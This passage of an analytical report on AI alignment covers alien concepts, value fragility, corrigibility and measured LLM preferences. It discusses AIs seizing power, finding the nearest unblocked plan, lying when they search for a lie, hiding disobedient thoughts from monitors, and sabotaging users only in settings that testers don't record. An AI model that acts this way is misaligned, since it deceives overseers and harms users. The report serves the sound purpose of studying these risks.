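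Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles on three or four of them, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%.

All four players improved, but the test was small. Each round had four puzzles per concept, so the percentages are based on 12 puzzles a round for three players and 16 for the fourth, who improved by only one puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated positions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to how AlphaZero plays. A 2025 journal version by Schut and colleagues describes the result as showing that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest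 human level, which seems fair as a claim about possibility.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to that same square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king, so a queen sacrifice would work several moves later. The grandmaster understood the idea after seeing the calculation. The lessons failed to teach another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle missed its move in a later one.

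Schut and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from priorities. AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces, and it puts less priority on getting its king to safety. If so, part of what looks like a foreign concept in chess is an unusual weighting of familiar ones. More importantly, AlphaZero has the same goal as its opponents, which is to win, and its strange concepts only help it find ways to do that. The study therefore gives good evidence of foreign concepts in a machine's planning, but none of foreign concepts in its goal. It also can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human understanding, because its filters kept only concepts that one network could teach another.

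Schut and colleagues used puzzles because grandmasters and AlphaZero have no common language. With a language model, researchers can try to add the missing words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a model and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of a concept. Using the new words in prompts could control flattery, wrong answers and text length, among other things. Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what each word meant. It described one word for wrong answers as meaning a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. Such descriptions could easily be false, so the researchers put them into prompts and measured whether they controlled the concepts too.

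Some of the descriptions contained what Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but affect the model similarly. People already had concepts of flattery and wrong answers, so the experiments don't uncover a foreign concept in the way the chess study tried to. But the synonyms are a small example of a model responding to ordinary English words in a way a reader wouldn't suspect.

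### Concepts beyond anyone's reach

Nobody can give an example of a concept that no human could learn. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer gets around this by imagining humans who must serve ants according to the ants' own concepts. In one of his stories, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, which sounds like what an ant would ask for. So they cover much of the land with anteater farms and drop the animals next to ant colonies, where the humans can spear them. The ants never find out why this keeps happening, because they have no way to understand what a farm is.

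Safer arrangements fail in other ways. In one story, humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another story, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood modern physics. It decides that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question means anything, because an ant that could understand the choice would not be an ant.

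He concludes that a superintelligence would have options to which human concepts are "an awkward fit at best". This is a different problem from the one in item 33. The ants can more or less grasp the farmers' goal of dead anteaters, but not the situation that serves it. In the schema, the instructor's fᵢ return no sensible value for some situations s, such as an anteater farm. An AI with a perfectly human goal would have the same trouble, because the goal would not clearly apply to most of what the AI could do.

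Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence would understand each subject only about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study. We could then still have a useful say, with effort and a lot of help. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this, and mentions quantum physics, which people still have little intuitive understanding of after a century. That example seems to count both for and against his doubt. Physicists have no good picture of what quantum mechanics describes, but they have learned to use it extremely well. Similarly, someone who could sort new cases as an AI does, without any feeling for why, would have learned its concept in the sense that matters for checking its goal.

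### Familiar words with shifted boundaries

Wrongly thinking that we share a concept with an AI may be more dangerous than knowing that we don't. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a word, "grue", that shows how this mistake can happen. An object is grue if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two claims differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before the date. Humans can easily learn what grue means, but a tester who watched an AI sort emeralds before the date couldn't tell whether it was sorting them by green or by grue.

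Grue is contrived, but training can favour one concept over a similar one for ordinary reasons. *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of a chatbot that learns from human ratings. Part of the system, the critic, learns to predict the rating a reply will get. It could check whether the reply matches what the system itself believes, which is more or less honesty, or whether it matches what the *user* believes. The two checks are about equally complicated, and they agree wherever the user is right. But people sometimes give a bad rating to a true statement they think is false, or a good one to a falsehood they don't catch. The second check predicts those ratings too, so training favours it. The example assumes the critic is trained from scratch, which isn't how today's language models are trained.

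Often nobody can say where the boundary has moved. Carlsmith mentions a photograph of a gorilla that an image classifier labels as a school bus after someone has added what looks like faint static. Anyone with access to a classifier can make such a picture by computing how each pixel affects the "school bus" score and changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. The classifier's category matches ours on ordinary photographs, but it also includes a huge number of pictures that no person would put there and that share no feature a person could see.

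### When a shifted boundary does harm

An AI's concept can have a slightly different boundary from the human one for years without doing any damage, if the cases where they differ never come up or don't matter when they do. Carlsmith imagines an honest agent and a "shmonest" one, which refuses to make a slightly different set of statements. He isn't convinced that the shmonest agent is unsafe. People also have slightly different conceptions of honesty, and they mostly manage to live with each other.

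The danger depends largely on how the agent uses its concept. If it uses shmonesty only to reject things it might otherwise have said, it will go wrong when it happens to consider a statement on which shmonesty and honesty differ. An agent that tried to say the most shmonest thing possible would be much worse, because it would look for extreme cases, where the two concepts are likely to differ most. Carlsmith acknowledges that refusals aren't entirely safe either. An agent that badly wants some long-term result and finds its plan blocked may look for the nearest plan that its rules allow.

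Suppose shmonesty permits one lie in a thousand. An agent that seldom thinks of lying will hardly ever lie. But if the agent is set on a result that only a lie can bring about, and it considers ten thousand lies, shmonesty will permit about ten, and the agent needs only one. Shmonesty permits the same lies in both cases, but in the second the agent is searching for them. Carlsmith hopes that developers can train refusals broad enough to cover the neighbouring plans, and it isn't clear to him that this is so hard. It isn't clear that it is easy either, and the difficulty probably depends on how long and how cleverly the agent searches.

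### Human words, and what an AI does with them

Language models seem unlikely to have alien concepts because, as Carlsmith argues, they probably learn ideas like honesty from human writing before anyone trains them to pursue anything. The forum post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* makes a stronger case that they would learn human concepts. Its writer struggles to imagine a simpler set of categories that would predict so much of what people write. "Betrayal" and "fairness" help a model predict text, just as "trees" does. The model won't have a precise definition of fairness, but neither do people. It could also learn something like "pretend to be honourable while amassing power", but people write about ordinary honour far more often.

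Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page of their book's supplement. They grant that training on human text makes human-like concepts more salient to an AI, but say that "this doesn't help much". They compare this to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with typing errors corrected, than the works of Shakespeare, but will produce neither. If human concepts have short words in an AI's "mental dictionary", some of them may become part of whatever drives the AI. But the resulting drives would have only a tenuous connection with what we mean by those words, and caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. They mention chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic as a sign of how strange the machinery already is.

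This reply concedes much of item 33, because it relies only on training failing to turn our concepts into the right motives, not on the AI lacking those concepts. Yudkowsky's comment on Wentworth's post is similar. Separately from the question of ontology, he worries about whether current methods can point an AI in any intended direction at all, and he guesses that this accounts for more of the disagreement. The monkey analogy doesn't settle whether they can. The monkeys type at random and don't improve with practice, whereas developers who train a model towards kindness start with a model that already has the concept, and they can correct what they see. The analogy assumes answers to how close this gets them to their goal and how close is close enough.

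A comment under *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives a better reason for doubt. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it is because a model of the environment will mirror the environment's structure. The part of an AI that assigns value learns instead from the reward, a single number with much less structure. The commenter granted that this part has to represent the world using the model's categories. Another commenter replied that it is biased towards those categories but doesn't have to use them, and that pretraining heavily biases the model itself towards human categories. On either view, an AI could understand kindness and still have values that, though built largely out of human categories, didn't correspond to any one of them.

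*What Values May an AI Learn?* uses the word "kludge" for a messy collection of patterns that happen to predict reward. An AI with such values would favour the helpful reply in training. A much more capable AI would have far more options, and the one it valued most might be something like filling the universe with text-like conversations that faintly resemble people solving a problem together. This concept is foreign to humans, because someone who had seen a thousand examples of what the AI valued still couldn't say which new conversations it would like. The post doesn't treat this outcome as certain. Its guess is that "helpfulness" won't be extremely complex in the AI's terms, and it suggests that an imperfect version of the intended values might lose some value without ending in catastrophe. It also argues that language models are mostly nice today partly because they start out from human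 reasoning, and that more reinforcement learning may weaken that influence. Some recent models write garbled reasoning before answering, but this is weak evidence that their goals are alien, since strange wording can go with ordinary aims.

### When the categories give way

An AI could start with a goal in exactly the right human concepts and later stop believing in them. Del Rivo distinguishes two ways a mind can change its view of what exists. In an *ontic shift*, it comes to believe in some particular thing, for example that there is a dog called Fido. In an *ontological shift*, it comes to accept or reject a whole class of things, for example by deciding that there are no such things as dogs. He worries that an AI could learn to be safe around human beings and then conclude that "human being" isn't a real category. He doesn't know how much of a problem this will be in practice, but thinks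 it could be significant.

Peter de Blanc had set out the general difficulty in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose an agent's goal is a function that gives a value to every state in its model of the world. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the new states have no values, and it can't plan until it has found some. One remedy is to look for a translation, ψ, that takes each state s′ of the new model to the state of the old one that behaves most like it, and then to use the old values:

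V_new(s′, c) = V(ψ(s′), c)

More than one translation may be reasonable, as happened with the human concept of death. For most of history a person's heart, breathing and brain stopped within minutes of one another, and one concept covered all three. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating in someone whose brain had permanently stopped working, and doctors had to decide which of the three had mattered. An AI that had learned from older cases to prevent deaths would face the same decision. One translation would have it keep the ventilator running and another would not, though both fit every death before ventilators existed. As in the grue problem, the earlier cases don't settle which translation is right, but here the AI may not know which one it meant either.

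Sometimes a human concept refers to nothing real, so an AI has nothing to translate it into. In an example Conitzer mentions, humans may care about what happens to ghosts, but an AI realises there are none. The AI could drop the goal, or it could decide that people really cared about respect for the dead and pursue that instead. The original goal does not determine which it should do.

The obvious precaution is to fix an AI's ontology, but Del Rivo thinks an agent that can't form new concepts may not be able to learn very much. He also sees no reason why an agent should have exactly one ontology, since people don't. People who have learned that a table is mostly empty space still put plates on it. An AI could likewise learn better physics and keep using the category "human being" to decide what to do. Its goal would be in danger if it insisted on restating everything it valued in the terms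 of its best theory, and nobody yet knows how to train an AI not to do this.

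## Familiar values in unfamiliar proportions

An AI could use all our categories and want only things that people want, yet still produce a world nobody would choose, because it cared about those things in the wrong proportions. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* makes the best-known argument that wrong proportions could be fatal. He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values reliably and in detail. The general form of this claim, that strongly optimising slightly wrong values yields a world worthless to humans, is called *value fragility*.

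### A mind without boredom

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, meaning our desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except this one. It works out the best possible experience, which need not be a strange one, and replays it until the end of time across all the space it can reach.

Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One mind enjoys the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels it has found the perfect lover without having met anyone. Another makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so it can't enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether this second mind is possible. All three minds have only ends that humans share, but each gives zero weight to something else that humans care about.

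The essay claims that more than one such loss would be fatal, but not that every one would be. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might even want to befriend an alien species that had independently evolved just these few things. So an alien could differ from us in many ways without alarming him. He has no objection to a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible aims, but he thinks such a future would come about only if something wanted it.

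One objection is that boredom is useful. A mind that never tried anything new would miss better options, so perhaps every capable mind will end up disliking repetition. Yudkowsky replies that this justifies exploring only as much as it helps an agent find better options. Most possible agents would explore efficiently for a while, then spend most of their time on the best thing they had found. This seems right. Such an agent has no reason to seek novelty once its search is over, but people want some novelty even when they already know what they like best.

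A value can also be present but fail to cover some cases. Parfit's example is a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If a surgeon offers him a mild operation on Wednesday or an agonising one on Tuesday, he chooses Tuesday, knowing how much it will hurt. When the day comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone and wishes he had chosen Wednesday, so he is also partly an example of context-bound drives.

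He understands pain and Tuesdays as we do, and his choice doesn't come from a factual mistake. A tester who only asked him to choose between Wednesdays and Fridays would find him ordinary. Similarly, an AI might protect everyone's health except that of people born in leap years, and a test that never mentioned birth years would not reveal the exception.

### Dividing a hundred units

A small example shows how much harm a wrong weight can do. Suppose we divide 100 units of resources between two goods, a and b, such as happiness and novelty, and humans value the result at √(a × b). If either good is missing, the value is zero, so no amount of happiness makes up for a total lack of novelty. The best split is 50/50, which has a value of 50.

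One AI maximises a^0.9 × b^0.1. Its weights are badly wrong, since it cares nine times as much about a as about b. It picks 90/10, and humans score 30. Another AI maximises 0.51a + 0.49b, which is close to our equal weights. But moving a unit from b to a always gains it 0.02, however little of b is left, so it picks 100/0 and humans score 0.

Now suppose humans value √a + √b instead. More of one good can then make up for the absence of the other, so the same choices do much less damage.

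| What the AI maximises | Its split | Human score if √(a × b) | Human score if √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human score itself | 50/50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| a^0.9 × b^0.1 | 90/10 | 30 (60% of the best) | 12.6 (89%) |
| 0.51a + 0.49b | 100/0 | 0 | 10 (71%) |

The schema from the first section separates errors in the weights from errors in the curves. Taking logarithms doesn't change which split anyone prefers, and it turns √(a × b) into ½ ln a + ½ ln b, a weighted sum with a logarithmic curve for each good. The AI that picked 90/10 has the right curves but the wrong weights. The AI that picked 100/0 does far more harm because its curves are wrong, even though its weights are nearly right. How bad a mistake is also depends on the shape of *human* values, since losing b entirely destroys all the value in one column and 29% in the other. The shape of the values therefore matters as much as the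 size of the error, and an argument for value fragility has to establish something about both.

The second AI wrecks everything for a gain of only 2%, since by its own measure the even split is worth 50 and the lopsided one 51. If it were content with anything within 2% of its best, it could accept the even split, but it could just as well settle on 99/1.

This AI would also look excellent on a test that compared its scores with ours on moderate splits, because its measure and the human score are within 3% of each other for any split between 40/60 and 60/40. Carlsmith describes the general pattern, known as *extremal Goodhart*, in which two measures can agree closely within a limited range of options but diverge when a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range.

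Carlsmith has yet to see anyone work this argument out rigorously. He also points out that it seems to prove too much. If slightly different values lead to ruin, then so should the slight differences between two people, or between one person's values this year and next. One possible answer is that people differ in their weights but share roughly the same curves. In the example, a person who maximised a^0.6 × b^0.4 would pick 60/40, which everyone else would still score 49 out of 50. That people's values are this similar is a guess and doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Carlsmith adds that some values aren't fragile in this way. Someone who mostly wants there to be no suffering could be fairly content with a universe of paperclips.

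### Some of our values, or a little of all of them

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer forecast the mind without boredom. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their book's supplement, they call it implausible, since engineers who could get that close to giving an AI human values could almost surely also keep it from acting before they had finished. They use the case to counter the common hope that an AI with partly human values would give us part of what we want. Having *some* human values, they argue, is different from having all of them at a low weight.

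The AI that maximises 0.51a + 0.49b has some human values, because it cares about both goods, but it leaves us nothing. Suppose it also gave a small weight to the human score, √(a × b), and maximised 0.51a + 0.49b + 0.1√(a × b). It would then pick about 60/40, for a human score of 49. Even with a weight of 0.01, it would pick about 95/5, for a score of 22.

That rescue works only because this AI hardly cares how the units are divided. Suppose instead that it maximises the number of paperclips plus 0.1√(a × b), and each unit makes one paperclip. A unit spent on people adds at most 0.05 to its total, while a unit spent on paperclips adds 1, so it spends all 100 on paperclips. A low weight on exactly the right thing helps if the AI's other goals are fully met or leave it nearly indifferent between its options, and may do nothing otherwise.

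Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would give human values even a small weight, but they consider what might happen if it did. Suppose it picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want", along with millions of other preferences, and uses a millionth of the universe to satisfy it. It might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might decide that all living things count nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences would also interfere. An AI that liked having humans around might still want to change us, just as people who love nature might want to get rid of parasites that eat their hosts alive.

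They offer these cases as illustrations and expect that reality will never start down this path. Some of the cases involve strange concepts rather than strange proportions. An AI that counts nematodes as people, for example, would only produce more nematodes if it gave people more weight. So the hope that an AI would care about us a little depends on its concepts as well as on how much weight it gives them.

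### Who needs exactly right values

Carlsmith accepts that an AI which optimises the long-term future extremely hard would need values that are exactly right, or at least a substantial weight on something exactly right, and that current methods probably won't produce this. But he rejects the assumption that we need such an AI. Yudkowsky calls it a *sovereign*, an AI whose values are so good that people could safely let it run everything without correcting it. Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. He thinks the worry about alien AIs is mostly the older worry about values that aren't exactly right.

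In the 100-unit example, a sovereign decides the split. The kind of AI that Carlsmith wants would leave the units to humans and help them decide what to do with them. If it cared slightly too much about a, its advice might lean towards a, and people could ignore it. On the standard argument, even a sovereign with perfect values would take control, because it could do more good in charge than by leaving decisions to humans, who quarrel and make mistakes.

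Carlsmith argues that what an AI does when it has a chance to take power depends on four things: how satisfied it is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants what the power would bring. If a strange long-term goal makes an AI want power a little, the other three can still outweigh that. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares largely assume that takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so any ambition would be enough. That may hold for a vastly superior AI, but he doubts it for the less powerful ones he hopes will help with safety research.

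As with shmonesty, refusals tolerate more error than goals do. If the AI that maximises 0.51a + 0.49b refuses any plan that leaves fewer than 20 units for b, it picks 80/20, for a human score of 40. If training went slightly wrong and the AI refused only plans that left fewer than 15, it would pick 85/15, for a score of 36. Without any refusal, the score would be zero. (Carlsmith would have the AI refuse earlier, at the point of taking control of the units at all.) He notes that people have at least sketched an argument for the fragility of value, but he hasn't seen a similar one for what he calls the *fragility of corrigibility*. That argument would have to show that slightly wrong criteria for refusing would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power, even if they had produced the same behaviour in training as the right criteria.

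But the AI is still searching for ways to get more a, like the agent that considered ten thousand lies. Suppose it can use one unit to make an imitation of b that satisfies its rule for the whole required amount. It then uses the other 99 units on a, no real b exists, and the human score is zero again. Carlsmith calls this problem the *nearest unblocked neighbor*. Better rules may not be enough to solve it. He says that, on the classic argument, even an AI that conformed perfectly to human ideals of duty and virtue would find some suitably virtuous way to take over if enough ways were open to it.

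A commenter under his essay thinks refusals will be shallower in AIs than in people. On this view, people follow norms reliably because they find it rewarding to approve of themselves, while the usual way of training AIs will aim most of their planning at results in the world. Rules against certain behaviour would then be outer constraints on a planner with other aims. The commenter expects a smart enough AI to get round them, for example by having disobedient thoughts that its monitors can't interpret.

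Refusals also raise again the question of how much weight a value should get. If a prohibition on lying has too little weight, the AI will lie whenever lying would gain it enough power. If it has too much, the AI may become so obsessed with reducing the chance that anything it does could count as a lie that it stops being useful. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea and that developers should use large but finite weights. Hitting a range of acceptable weights is easier than hitting an exact value, but the range may shrink as the AI gets better at finding ways to gain from breaking the prohibition.

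Carlsmith's reply seems sound for an AI that has few chances to seize power and only moderate skill at finding more, but it is much weaker for a superintelligence. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep AIs smarter than us from taking power.

### Measuring an AI's weights

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how existing language models weigh possible events against each other. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

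They then fitted a statistical model in which the value of each outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If one set of averages predicts choices that the researchers held back from the fit, the choices are consistent with a single ranking. Larger models fitted better. Their preferences also ran in a circle less often: for the largest models, the chance of preferring x to y, y to z and z to x was below 1%.

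To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers N of each group X and fitted the curve

U_X(N) = k_X ln(N) + m_X

The model values two quantities equally where their utility curves reach the same height. By this measure GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade roughly 10 lives from the United States for 1 from Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues say the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

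The logarithm in the curve can turn a modest gap in utility into a large ratio, so a ratio of ten to one may reflect a weaker preference than it suggests. If two groups have the same slope k, the exchange rate is e^(Δm/k), where Δm is the gap between their values of m. With k = 1, a gap of 2.3 gives ten to one. With k = 0.5, a gap of 1.15 is enough, on a scale where the fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3.

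The exchange rates also don't determine how the model would divide help between groups. If it valued a mixed outcome by adding the two groups' curves, and the curves had equal slopes, it would divide 100 rescues evenly between two countries, whatever the gap in m, because m is a constant that no division changes. It could therefore prefer one Japanese life to nine American ones when it has to choose between them, and still divide rescues evenly between the two countries. These comparisons can't show whether it would, because each outcome concerned a single group.

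Even if taken at face value, these weights may not be alien in the sense used here. Many people value some nationalities or religions above others, and putting oneself ahead of a stranger is a very common human preference. No person may ever have held GPT-4o's particular combination of values, but each part is recognisable. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o discounts future money hyperbolically, as people tend to.

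### Whether the preferences are stable

The measured rankings change little under many changes of wording. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside logs of software work. For GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with separate rankings for religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and no model fell below 88.9% in any of the four domains.

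These checks still required the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers with and without a neutral option. Its answers ranked countries when it had to lean one way, but it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality when it could say "neutral". *Mind the Gap* (2026) extended the comparison to 24 models, which could answer that they had no preference or that it depends. Between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences were one of these neutral answers.

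Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They noticed that models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and argued that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the fitted rankings more accurate. But averaging can't reveal that a model is nearly indifferent if it slightly favors the same outcome every time, because a slight, consistent preference produces an orderly ranking just as a strong one does. This differs from error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs, because the slight preference can be perfectly consistent.

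The neutral answers aren't decisive either. Developers train chatbots to avoid ranking nationalities, so a "neutral" answer may politely hide a real difference. To tell a hidden preference from a tiny lean, a tester would have to see whether the ranking affects what the model does when nobody is asking about it, for example when it sorts requests for medical aid. Mazeika and colleagues took a step in this direction with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time, but they were still answering questions about preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle refers to "A Utility-Behavior Gap". Such a gap would make exchange rates a poor guide to how a model would act.

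Training can also change the measured weights. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, using another language model to play people whose profiles came from US census data. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the assembly's choices. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a bias, though it doesn't show that the model would match real citizens. The result is also weak evidence about value fragility. An AI could match people on nine choices in ten and still prefer a 100/0 split to a 50/50 one, and the test counted only how often the model agreed with the assembly, not how much was at stake when it disagreed.

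## Drives that depend on context or add up to no single goal

Measuring an AI's weights assumes that it has only one set of them. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) thinks a very intelligent AI probably won't have just one. According to his hot mess theory, agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent, meaning that their behaviour fits the pursuit of a single, consistent goal less well. If the theory is right, a misaligned AI would be dangerous in roughly the way a badly run factory is, and the paperclip maximiser would be a poor guide to it.

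### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein points out that the usual story of AI catastrophe requires an AI that is smarter than people and pursues one goal so consistently that it overthrows governments as a step towards it. He calls this consistency *supercoherence*, meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. When a language model misbehaves, he says, it usually does something poorly thought out, and a small change in the wording of the prompt can make it do something else. It is almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of its instructions.

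To test the theory, he asked 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning to list entities and rank them. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. One person did two of these jobs. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

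Sohl-Dickstein presented this as a pilot study. His raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. He also suggested that crows might seem less coherent than sea anemones only because people understand less of what crows do.

Several replies in a LessWrong discussion of his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, took this doubt further. One commenter thought the raters had taken coherence to mean simplicity. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever when it is short of water, yet it seems more coherent than a rat because a short description covers nearly everything it does. The commenter also suspected that the result for organisations came from how they got onto the list. People think of notable organisations, and an organisation can become notable by being clever or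 by being focused. Among notable organisations, the less clever will therefore tend to be more focused, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general.

Even a perfect survey wouldn't show that an incoherent AI is safe. Another commenter rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument as if an amoeba were reassuring other amoebas about humans. Humans are much less coherent than amoebas, yet they kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, mostly without noticing. Sohl-Dickstein had seen part of this problem himself, writing that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while the fraction halves, the agent still becomes five times as effective.

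So the theory is better read as a claim about what kind of harm to expect. Sohl-Dickstein expects something closer to industrial accidents or misinformation than to human extinction. He also expects the harm to be less surprising, because an incoherent AI would be visibly incoherent at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent one might cooperate until its goal conflicted with ours.

### Ten runs of the same task

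Three years later Sohl-Dickstein was part of a team that tried to replace the rankings with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran AI models on the same tasks many times over and split their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

*Bias* is the gap between the target and the model's average result. *Variance* measures how widely the runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it ranges from 0, when every run goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the errors come entirely from scatter.

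The measure is easiest to understand with a task that a model either passes or fails. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let the target be 1. If the model passes in a share p of its runs, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Together they come to 1 − p, which is the failure rate, and so

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A model that fails all ten of its runs has a squared bias of 1 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. With five passes out of ten, squared bias and variance are both 0.25 and error-incoherence is 0.5. With nine passes, squared bias is 0.01, variance is 0.09 and error-incoherence is 0.9. With ten passes, the error is zero, so error-incoherence is undefined.

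On a single pass-or-fail task, then, error-incoherence is the success rate. For a set of tasks, one can divide the total variance by the total error. The result is the chance that the model will succeed if we pick a failed run at random and let it try that task again. This is useful to know about a tool because it shows how much a second attempt would help. But a model that fails once in a thousand runs scores 0.999, and one that always fails scores 0.

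The score also depends on how much detail the tester records. Suppose a model splits its answers to a four-option question evenly among the three wrong options. If the tester records only right and wrong, the model scores 0. If the tester records which option it chose and uses a standard measure called the Brier score, the model scores one third.

### Failing at random and failing by setting

The first section of this report described an assistant that gives a user excellent advice in a chat window but plants faults in that user's software project. Suppose it does both every time. To compare it with an assistant that sabotages the user everywhere and another that fails at random, we can run all three ten times in each setting.

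| Assistant | Good runs in chat | Good runs in the project | Error-incoherence, settings kept apart | Error-incoherence, settings mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotages everywhere | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails at random | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sabotages only in the project | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

The assistant that sabotages only in the project has no variance in either setting, because it fails the same way every time in the project and makes no errors in chat. By the measure, it is as consistent as the assistant that sabotages everywhere, though no single list of weights describes it. A tester who forgot to record the setting would see ten good runs and ten bad ones, and couldn't tell this assistant from one that fails at random. Someone has to decide whether to count the setting as part of the task or as noise, because the formula doesn't determine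 this.

If an AI's drives are context-bound, anyone who knows the context can predict what it will do, whereas random failure produces different results in the same context. A tester can tell these apart by repeating one setting enough times to see how much the results vary, then changing the setting. If the results change far more between settings than between repeats, they depend on context. Even then, the single hidden hostile goal described earlier could produce the same pattern.

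Running an assistant ten times and comparing the results will expose many of the faults it plants at random, but not a fault it plants in the project every time, because all ten runs will agree.

### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which were then at or near the frontier. They used multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and 5,700 from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. They collected 30 answers to each question, three for each of ten different sets of worked examples placed in the prompt. Some of the variance they measured therefore came from changing the examples, so in this part of the work they counted sensitivity to context as incoherence.

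Hägele and colleagues also ran the models 30 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and recorded which automatic tests the models' code passed. They asked safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals, and collected 30 answers to each. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers in almost every sample. The researchers chose that example because its variance was among the highest.

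Their firmest finding is that error-incoherence rose on every task and for every frontier model as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, they split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

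Accuracy can stay the same while error-incoherence rises because the same number of failures can be spread differently across questions. Suppose a model always gets one question right and always gets another wrong. Its accuracy is 50% and its error-incoherence is 0. If it instead gets each question right half the time, its accuracy is still 50% but its error-incoherence is 0.5.

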